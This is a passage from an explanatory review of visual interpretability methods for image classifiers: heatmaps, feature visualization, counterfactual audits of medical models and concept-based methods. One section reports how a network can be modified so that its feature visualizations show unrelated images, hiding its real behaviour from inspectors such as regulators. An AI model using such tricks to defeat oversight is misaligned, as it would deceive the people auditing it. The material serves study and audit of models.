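The second layer makes a large difference for tumors, which are often smaller than a grid cell. Pituitary tumors cover an average of 0.9 cells in the last grid but 12.7 in the finer one. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside these tumors 27.7% of the time with two layers, up from 7.3%. The method takes only 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

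Adding a finer layer seems to help only if the weights can also vary from cell to cell. When the researchers fused the same two layers but gave each channel a single weight, the pointing-game result on brain scans got 1.8 points worse instead of 17.5 points better.

The faithfulness scores didn't improve along with the location. Insertion hardly changed, and deletion got clearly worse. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the test, because erasing scattered pixels disrupts a scan less than erasing one solid patch. That is plausible, but there is still no evidence that the sharper map is more faithful. The cleaning step also loses some accuracy. On photographs, the method keeps only one pattern, which holds about a third of the squared gradients, and the researchers acknowledge that this trades fidelity for concentration.

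### Where the extra sharpness comes from

A crisp edge in a heatmap could mark where the network's evidence ends, where an early layer happened to respond, or just where the photograph has an edge, and these cases can look identical.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues show most clearly that a heatmap can find tumors fairly well while hardly depending on the diagnosis. They gave the final layer of their brain-scan classifier random weights and correlated the new maps with the old ones. The correlation was 0.27 for HiResCAM, 0.28 for SVD-Fusion CAM with two layers and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, but 0.92 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM had done better in the pointing game on these scans than any other older method, at 30.7%.

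The likely reason is that LayerCAM ignores negative gradients. Suppose 100 channels have an activation of 1 in one cell, but only ten do in another. Suppose also that the network's weights are random, so each gradient is equally likely to be 1 or −1. LayerCAM gives the cells values of about 50 and 5, so its map shows where the network is active. In HiResCAM, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The researchers tested LayerCAM only on the deepest layer, but its designers meant it to combine several layers, so the full method might do better or worse.

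Poly-CAM and CAMERAS both passed randomization tests, in which their maps visibly changed. This is fairly reassuring for CAMERAS, since all of its detail comes from the last layer. It is weaker evidence about Poly-CAM's fine detail. Every refined Poly-CAM map is a product that includes the coarse map, so the whole picture changes when randomization moves the coarse map's hot regions, even if the early layers would produce the same lines inside any hot region. A better test would keep the coarse map fixed, randomize only the weights used to combine the early channels, and check whether the lines move.

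FG-CAM's rule for dividing contributions uses only positive weights, and Sixt and colleagues proved that repeating such a rule over many layers makes the maps for different classes converge. FG-CAM starts from cells that already depend on the class, so it can still separate a cat from a dog beside it. Within the cat, however, the detail may be nearly the same for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat". A randomization test would have been a useful first check, but Qiu and colleagues didn't run one.

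Learned feature upsamplers are the clearest case of heatmap detail that comes from outside the classifier's decision. FeatUp (2024), the best known, enlarges a network's feature maps before anyone makes a heatmap from them. In one version, each new value is a weighted average of nearby cells, with more weight on cells where the photograph looks similar to the pixel being filled in. Training adjusts the upsampler until the enlarged maps, when shrunk again, match the features that the network computes for slightly shifted or zoomed copies of the photograph. Those copies contain some real information about positions within a cell, but the photograph strongly influences where the boundaries go.

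If a cell on a cat's head has a heat of 0.8 and its neighbor on the sofa has 0.2, ordinary interpolation gives the pixels halfway between them 0.5. For a fur-colored pixel there, a guided upsampler might give the head cell 90% of the weight, for a heat of 0.74. For a sofa-colored pixel next to it, the sofa cell might get 90%, for a heat of 0.26. The heatmap then has a crisp edge along the cat's outline, but the edge would be in the same place even if the network had relied on a strip of sofa beside the ear. Randomizing the classifier would change which regions are hot, but their borders would still follow the edges in the photograph.

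Jalwana and colleagues make a similar argument against any sharpening that uses outside information. CAMERAS therefore uses plain bilinear interpolation, which they conjecture keeps a map faithful to the network. A guided upsampler still works well for outlining objects. When it is used for explanation, though, it is safest to trust the map only at the scale of the original cells, unless changing pixels on either side of an edge confirms that the network treats them differently.

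### What a perfectly sharp map leaves out

Sharp heatmaps help most when a person can recognize the evidence once everything else is hidden. VGG-16 labeled one photograph "strawberry" although it showed something else. When Englebert and colleagues used the Poly-CAM map as a mask, the part left visible looked like a strawberry. A 14 by 14 heatmap would probably have left too much of the surroundings visible for people to see the resemblance.

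Even so, one number per pixel can't express everything about where the evidence is. Englebert and colleagues found that background features often matter when removed from a complete photograph but add little when shown alone. Two different maps would therefore be correct for the same decision, one for the effect of removing each feature and one for the effect of showing it alone.

The larger gap is that even a perfect map, in which every bright pixel on the salamander's spots really did raise the score, would not show which property of the spots mattered. The spots are yellow, roundish, scattered over the back and set against black skin. A network that needed only yellow patches would produce the same map as one that needed round ones. Telling the two apart would require turning the spots blue or stretching them into stripes, and seeing which change lowers the score.

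## From 2021: Images made to show what a network responds to

Some methods create a new image, or alter an existing one, to show the pattern a network responds to. To produce anything a person can recognize, most of them need either constraints that researchers write by hand or an image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. Some of the detail in the result may therefore come from the constraints or the generator and not from the classifier.

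### Feature visualization: from noise to a picture

Backpropagation shows how to change each pixel to raise a class score slightly. Feature visualization makes that change, computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats this many times. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and look for the image with the highest response,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

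where $f$ can be a channel's response in one cell, its response over the whole grid, or a class score. They got better pictures from class scores than from probabilities, which can rise just because other classes' scores fall.

Collecting the photographs that produce the strongest responses is an alternative, but they may not show whether the channel depends on a dog's eyes or its face, because the two nearly always appear together. Optimization should add only what raises the response.

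Optimizing an image without constraints mostly adds noise, in the form of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly raise the network's response but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think strides and pooling are an important part of the reason, because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

One remedy is to blur the image at each step or penalize differences between neighboring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step. Suppose a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel gives a response of 5, but −5 when it moves by one pixel. Random shifts average these to zero, while a stripe 20 pixels wide gives nearly the same response after a small shift. A third technique describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine,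 and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. With $z$ for the waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the step that turns them into pixels and $\tau$ for a random transformation, the search becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)))\big].$$

Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They didn't use an image generator for these pictures. A generator gives the most realistic results, but they warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator.

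Handwritten constraints cause a milder version of this problem. If the method discourages fine detail, a lack of fine detail in the picture isn't evidence that the network doesn't respond to it.

A single picture can also show too little. The picture made for one channel looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues made several pictures for the channel and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the channel included one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to the fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so it did not correspond to any single object.

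### Photographs are at least as helpful

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these pictures help people predict what a channel responds to. Participants saw reference images for a channel in GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images or real photographs, and included examples of very strong and very weak responses. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

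In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then ran a harder test. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the channel's response most, and in the other, where it reduced the response least. The researchers and 323 online workers had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more strongly.

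| Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, same references | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one reference | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

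Synthetic images helped in every case, but photographs helped more in the first task and about as much in the second. Experts did no better than other people in the first task. Channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

One objection to the first task is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover how a network handles natural images. That is fair, but their task barely tests the supposed strength of synthetic images. If eyes and faces always appear together, a person can choose the right photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to eyes or to faces.

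Covering one part of a photograph tests this directly, so finding no advantage there is more damaging. But the task may be too hard to reveal small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried reference photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and these didn't help more than the others either.

Neither test covers patterns that appear in no available photograph, such as a planted trigger that nobody suspects. Synthetic images should be most useful for these patterns.

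Newer methods are designed to produce more recognizable pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) steers the optimization toward the feature statistics of real images and uses measures of which information in the network is relevant. This may well make the pictures easier to read, but some of their natural appearance then comes from the real images.

### Networks with misleading visualizations

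Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to what a network does with photographs. They added a few units to GoogLeNet, including a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the course of optimization. With $F$ for the "feather" score, $D$ for the "donut" score and $k$ for a very large number, the new output works like this:

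$$A = \max(D - kE,\, 0) + \max(F - k(1 - E),\, 0).$$

Here is an example with made-up scores and $k = 1{,}000$:

| | Photograph of a feather | Photograph of a donut | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather score $F$ | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Donut score $D$ | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Detector $E$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New output $A$ | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The new output equals the feather score on photographs but the donut score on noise, so feature visualization draws a donut. When the researchers changed every class output in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

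A second trick, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually produce much stronger responses than any photograph. The researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive until a response exceeds the range that natural images produce. All 512 channels in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible. They also compared an unmodified GoogLeNet's responses to a class's visualization with its responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored around 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network, which means the responses to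 a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a synthetic cat. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference from real images is harmless, since a synthetic image of a cat doesn't need natural lighting or fine texture. But the scores are also low in layers that respond to object parts, and in those layers a good image of a cat should resemble real cats.

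The researchers also proved a theorem about what one can infer from a visualization. Suppose a unit's response ranges from 0 to 1, and a person knows exactly which images give the lowest and highest responses. If they guess 0.5 for every other image, they will never be off by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly predicting whether a new image's response is closer to 0 or to 1, because two functions can have the same highest and lowest points and behave completely differently in between.

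The theorem describes a worst case. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so real channels must be more predictable than that, at least for photographs with very strong or very weak responses. The human tests support the recommendation by Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and to always look at real photographs too.

### Feature accentuation exaggerates a photograph

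A general picture of what activates "truck" doesn't explain why a network labeled a particular barber shop as a truck. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, therefore start the optimization from the photograph itself, $x_0$, and exaggerate whatever raises the response. The method maximizes

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert, \qquad x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z),$$

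where $h$ gives the responses in an early layer. The first term rewards a stronger response and the second keeps the image close to the original. If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the photograph. If it is too large, nothing visible changes. As in feature visualization, the method adjusts waves instead of pixels. At each step it averages over 16 random crops with added noise.

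The distance is measured in an early layer because pixel distance would allow faint patterns everywhere. Suppose one image is a uniform gray of 0.50, another is a uniform 0.52, and a third has stripes of both shades. The striped image differs from each uniform one at only half the pixels, while the uniform images differ from each other at every pixel. By pixel distance, the striped image is closer to each uniform image than they are to each other. Early layers contain edge detectors, which respond to the stripes but not to the uniform images, so distance measured there penalizes stripes much more.

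This method doesn't use an image generator. The crops, the waves and $\lambda$ all affect the result, but none of them has learned what a truck looks like, so truck-like detail must come from the classifier. (Later methods climb along pullbacks, which are directions computed from a network's effective weights.)

For the barber shop, the accentuated image suggests that the network mistook a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In another photograph, which the network labeled "chainsaw", accentuation made the orange tips of some arrows look like a handle and their gray shafts like a blade. These are good hypotheses, which one could test by covering the curtain or recoloring the arrows.

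An exaggerated pattern may not have been in the photograph at all. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, the method produced bus-like features, even though the iguana strongly lowered the "school bus" score. A photograph that is already a perfect example of the class hardly changes. The amount of change therefore doesn't show how much evidence the original contained.

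They solve this by showing the accentuated image only where a heatmap is strong. They scale the heatmap using values from many photographs, so that an image with no evidence can stay completely masked. For the misclassified photographs they used Grad-CAM, so the location again comes from a coarse grid and the accentuation supplies the pattern.

They also tested whether the images help people predict what activates a unit. For each of 50 units in GoogLeNet, participants saw a patch of a photograph that activated the unit and chose which of two similar patches would also activate it. The 98 people without an explanation were right 50.3% of the time. The 97 who also saw the patch that activated the unit most, from a set of 50,000 photographs, were right 55.9% of the time, and the 98 who also saw an accentuated image were right 58.4%.

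That is a small gain, and the test favors accentuation because the researchers deliberately chose patches unlike the strongest example. People did best with accentuation for 22 of the units and with no explanation for 17.

Accentuated images did better than ordinary visualizations on the similarity check from Geirhos and colleagues. The network's responses to them resembled its responses to photographs of the same class more than its responses to those photographs resembled each other. This is less surprising because accentuated images start as correctly classified photographs, but it shows that the exaggeration didn't push them onto an unnatural path through the network.

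### Changing an image until the class flips

A counterfactual image answers a different question: what would have to change for the classifier to choose another class? The usual goal is the smallest change that flips the class,

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the classifier assigns } x' \text{ to the target class},$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. On its own, this often gives a useless answer. The slightly altered panda that VGG-16 labeled "busby" is a very small change, but looking at it explains nothing.

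Most methods therefore use an image generator to keep the result realistic. Suppose a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves only by whether there is snow. A generator that has learned from real photographs might replace the snow with grass and also change the animal's face, because the background and the animal usually go together. The predicted class changes, and a person would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the face.

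Researchers who audit medical classifiers have tried to limit this problem by measuring the effect of each change separately or by training the generator to avoid irrelevant changes.

### Eyeliner and low hemoglobin

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers for eight tasks involving photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Their method, StylEx, trains a generator to reproduce each image so that the classifier gives nearly the same output for the copy. This makes the generator more likely to represent features that affect the classifier's output, even subtle ones.

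The generator represents an image as a list of numbers that control its appearance. StylEx raises and lowers one number at a time, runs the classifier on the resulting images, and keeps the numbers that most often change the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looked at the altered images and discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

Reassuringly, the cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped opacities in the lens, which doctors also look for. The low-hemoglobin classifier responded to faint blood vessels in the membrane covering the eye, a known sign, but also to thick eyeliner. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a clue to sex. The vessels and the eyeliner are so close together that a coarse heatmap could easily have covered both.

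Darker chest X-rays were more likely to get the label "abnormal". (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction.) The panel suggested that portable machines explain this, because hospitals often use them for sicker patients and their images vary more in exposure. A heatmap could hardly show this, because brightness is a property of the whole image.

StylEx measures the effect of each change with the classifier itself, so there is good evidence that the changes affect the prediction. The names for the changes are less certain. One number in the generator might control several features, and a feature that the generator doesn't represent can't appear in the results. The experts couldn't describe some of the changes. Lang and colleagues also stress that their method doesn't establish what causes a disease, and that their type of generator struggles with images that vary widely in pose and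 background.

### Pink skin and melanoma

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection was of ordinary photographs and the other was of images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

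The generator made two versions of each original, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these versions helps to separate the classifier's influence from the generator's. For example, if the generator always smooths the skin slightly, both versions have smoother skin, so the smoothing isn't a difference between them. The researchers also changed the training so that the generator would alter a feature only if this moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

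Two dermatologists examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and described every difference in their own words.

| Feature | Do dermatologists use it? | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Yes, as a sign of melanoma | Usually more malignant |
| More colors in the lesion | Yes, as a sign of melanoma | Usually more malignant |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Not in established guidelines | Depends on the classifier |
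| Pinker surrounding skin | Not commonly | Depends on the classifier |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Not commonly | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. But frequency isn't a direct measure of importance, because it also depends on how often a feature occurs and how easily a dermatologist notices it.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which the researchers used ordinary color correction, not a generator, to make 20,260 images more or less pink and ran the classifiers again. As the counterfactuals had suggested, pinker images shifted the output of a classifier called DeepDerm toward benign and the output of an app called Scanoma toward malignant. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm. This confirms that color itself affects these classifiers, so different lighting or camera settings could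 change a diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues could not check most other features this way, because no reliable tool can add hair or an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The generators also mixed up some features. Malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could mean either a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting. The researchers couldn't tell which the classifiers responded to, but either could make the classifiers less reliable for people with dark skin.

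### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* reports that experts in eye disease could hardly distinguish its images from real ones. But realism mainly shows how good the generator is, not whether it changed the features the classifier uses. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly judged counterfactuals by how realistic they look and how little they change the original image.

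Several papers try to give the generator less freedom. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) first uses a visual explanation to choose the region to edit. This prevents irrelevant changes elsewhere, but the generator can still add its own detail inside the region. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the classifier into the generator and lets users switch named features on and off. The edits explain that built-in classifier, so they are less useful for auditing an existing one.

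*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes counterfactuals without a generator, so no generator influences the result. It finds the evidence that the classifier uses in images of the target class and transfers it to the image under study. The paper argues that the most informative counterfactual for an audit is an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if it isn't the most realistic one. But if the result is visibly patched, the classifier may again be reacting to something unfamiliar.

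Researchers can also choose the change themselves. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests whether classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) rely on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers trained classifiers on data with ten levels of association between direction and disease. They generated a version of each test image as if taken from the other direction and checked whether the prediction changed. This revealed shortcuts that did not show up in accuracy scores, and adding such images to the training data made the classifiers rely less on those shortcuts.

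For comparison, the researchers also flipped the original images and slightly changed their colors. These controls lack any traces a generator might leave, so they can't rule out that a classifier responds to such traces. Comparing classifiers with different training data is a better safeguard. If all the classifiers are given the same generated images, and those trained with a stronger association change their predictions more often, the generator's traces alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

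## 2022–2026: Breaking a decision into concepts

An altered image shows a pattern by changing the photograph, but the image generator may cause some of the change. Concept methods leave the photograph unchanged and split up the network's response to it. Grad-CAM adds up all the channels in a cell, so its heatmap doesn't show whether a hot cell contains stripes, grass or both. A concept method groups the channel responses into recurring patterns, called concepts, and reports how much each one matters, usually with example images and often with a separate heatmap.

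### Concepts that the user supplies

The approach goes back to TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. A user who wonders whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects some pictures with stripes and some without. The program records the network's responses to them in one layer and finds the direction $v$ in the space of channels that best separates the two groups. With $a$ for the layer's responses to a photograph, a little more of the concept changes the class score at the rate

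$$\nabla_a S_c \cdot v.$$

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes one way to score the concept: average this rate over all the pictures that the network assigns to the class. A statistical test then compares this average with the average for a direction made from random pictures.

TCAV can test for properties that have no single location in an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affected a network's score for "doctor". Grad-CAM could show only that the doctor and nurse classifier used faces and hair. But TCAV users have to think of the concept first and find pictures of it, so the method is little help with a cue that nobody suspects.

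### CRAFT: concepts from pieces of photographs

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract a class's concepts without any names or examples from the user:

1. Collect photographs that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes.
2. Cut them into crops and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer, and average each channel over the grid. At the last layer of ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers per crop.
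4. Find a small set of patterns that, added together in different amounts, nearly reproduce the numbers for every crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 patterns.
5. Estimate how much each pattern affects the class score.
6. For a given photograph, make a heatmap for each pattern.

Step 4 is non-negative matrix factorization. With $A$ for the table of responses, which has a row for each crop and a column for each channel, it solves

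$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\top} \rVert_F^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of $U$ shows how much of each concept is in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add together, not cancel, which tends to produce patterns that people recognize. The user sees the crops that contain the most of a concept and can also generate an image of it with feature visualization.

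For step 5, the program multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the channel responses and runs the rest of the network. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the resulting class score and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. This is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. Suppose the score is $8m_1 + 4m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the random numbers. The variances are in the ratio 64 to 16, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The index therefore exaggerates the lead of the stronger concept. It also has no sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 8 would get 0.8 too.

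If the crops for a concept show a mix of different things, one can split the concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeating the factorization on them at an earlier layer.

A ResNet-50's concepts for "chain saw" included the engine and the blade, but also human heads, jeans, vegetation and tree trunks. A ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear while shoveling snow.

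### One heatmap in two parts

For example, the factorization of a layer with three channels might find two concepts, "stripes" and "grass". One unit of "stripes" is a response of 3, 1 and 0 in the three channels, and one unit of "grass" is a response of 0, 1 and 2. The channels' weights for "zebra" are 1, 1 and 1.5, so a unit of either concept adds 4 to the heat.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
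|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel responses | 6, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Units of stripes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units of grass | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Heat for "zebra" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Part from stripes | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Part from grass | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The ordinary heatmap has three equally hot cells. The two parts show that half of the evidence for "zebra" is grass, and that cell C, perhaps at the animal's feet, contains both. In general, with $u_r$ for the amount of concept $r$ in a cell, the heat divides as

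$$\sum_k w_k^c A^k = \sum_r u_r \Big(\sum_k w_k^c W_{kr}\Big).$$

In a real network, the concepts reproduce the responses only approximately, so some of the heat belongs to no concept.

CRAFT typically makes its concept maps by applying Grad-CAM to the amount of a concept instead of the class score, so a "grass" map shows where the grass is, whether or not grass affects the "zebra" score. The Sobol index measures a concept's effect on the class score, but for the class in general and not for one photograph.

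### What people learned from CRAFT

Fel and colleagues repeated the three prediction tasks from Colin and colleagues' study, with 22 to 32 new participants for each concept method and task. They compared CRAFT with ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups the segments. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over three rounds. The first two rows come from the earlier study.

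| Explanation shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, example crops only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with concept maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT did very well on huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM already helped a lot. On leaves, CRAFT was only about a point better than the plain gradient.

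The fox result is more troubling for concept methods. CRAFT is meant to supply what Colin and colleagues thought the heatmaps lacked on this task, yet people using it did no better than with Grad-CAM, and worse than with no explanation. CRAFT's concepts may have been too broad to separate the width of an ear from its pointed tip, or the classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that people can learn.

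A separate experiment tested whether the concepts are coherent. Participants saw five crops and picked the one from a different concept, which they would get right 20% of the time by guessing. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%. With sub-concepts, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement could be due to chance. People can therefore see that the crops belong together, but this doesn't show that they would name the pattern correctly.

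The concepts depend on training. When the network's weights were random, the concepts for "chain saw" mostly reflected the overall colors of the crops.

### Concept Relevance Propagation: one map per channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split a heatmap without computing new concepts. Their method, CRP, treats each channel as a concept and builds on the shares of layer-wise relevance propagation. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives

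$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

of that unit's share $R_j$. CRP takes the following steps:

1. Pass the class score back to a chosen layer, and add up the shares within each channel to see which channels matter most.
2. Pick one channel and set the shares of all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Continue to the pixels, which gives a map for that channel alone.
4. Show photographs in which the same channel contributed strongly to a prediction.

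The shares always add up to the same total. If two channels hold 6 and 4 of a score of 10, the values in their separate maps sum to 6 and 4, and adding the two maps together gives the original map.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map was strongest on the head. The separate maps showed that a red patch and a black eye mattered there, but the dotted texture of the body contributed most overall. The dots cover a large area, so each pixel gets only a little of their contribution, which may be why the ordinary map made the head look more important.

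Choosing a channel's example images by contribution instead of response strength can change what the channel seems to detect. In a VGG-16 that classified a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, several channels seemed to detect white strokes, but the photographs in which they contributed most showed written characters. One channel also helped the network recognize whistles, mops and can openers from similar watermarks. For other classes, it responded legitimately to a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels that contributed most at the watermark, the network still recognized the safe, so it used the watermark but did not depend on it.

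Two channels can also respond in the same place but have opposite effects, which a map of their responses would not show. In another VGG-16, four channels all responded to the buttons of a remote control. The channels for round buttons raised the "remote control" score, while one for keyboard keys lowered it. For a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed.

For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. They showed each kind of explanation to 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

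| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps did about as well as guessing but were the most confident in their answers. CRP led to the best answers, although people rated it the least clear. The researchers had told everyone which cue to look for, so the study doesn't show whether CRP would reveal a cue people didn't already know about.

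CRP also inherits the weaknesses of relevance propagation. If the propagation rule uses only positive contributions, the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved would make the maps of different channels look alike after enough layers. A single channel may also respond to several unrelated things, which splitting the heatmap by channel doesn't separate.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for channels with several meanings is that a network represents more patterns than it has channels, using a different mixture of channels for each. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these patterns. Its input is the list of numbers for one patch of an image, such as the 768 numbers of a transformer token. In a common version, it computes

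$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b,$$

where $x$ is the token and $z$ is a much longer list, often with thousands of entries. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. If the only entries left for a patch are 5 for one feature and 4 for another, the autoencoder has described the token as five units of the first pattern plus four of the second.

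Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that this solves the same problem as the earlier methods. Each one approximates a table of responses $A$ by amounts $Z$ times patterns $D$, and they differ in what they allow:

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| ACE | Each piece of an image belongs to exactly one concept |
| ICE | The concepts are at right angles to one another |
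| CRAFT | Amounts and patterns can't be negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the amounts, and only a few can be above zero |

The practical advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can learn thousands of concepts from all of ImageNet, while CRAFT describes one class with 25.

### 6,600 features in vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers: an ordinary classifier, DINOv2 (trained without labels) and CLIP (trained on images with captions). They described 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, using the images and patches that activated each feature most.

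The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and single channels without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the channels in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

Early features responded to colors and lines, and later ones to parts and whole objects. One early feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay within a single patch. A later one responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Some features indicated only position, such as a row or column of the image.

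Kim and colleagues then traced which features affect one another and drew the results as diagrams. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features in the early layers responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in the middle layers, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared near the end. To keep the diagrams readable, they averaged each feature over all the image patches, so the diagrams don't show where in the picture a feature mattered.

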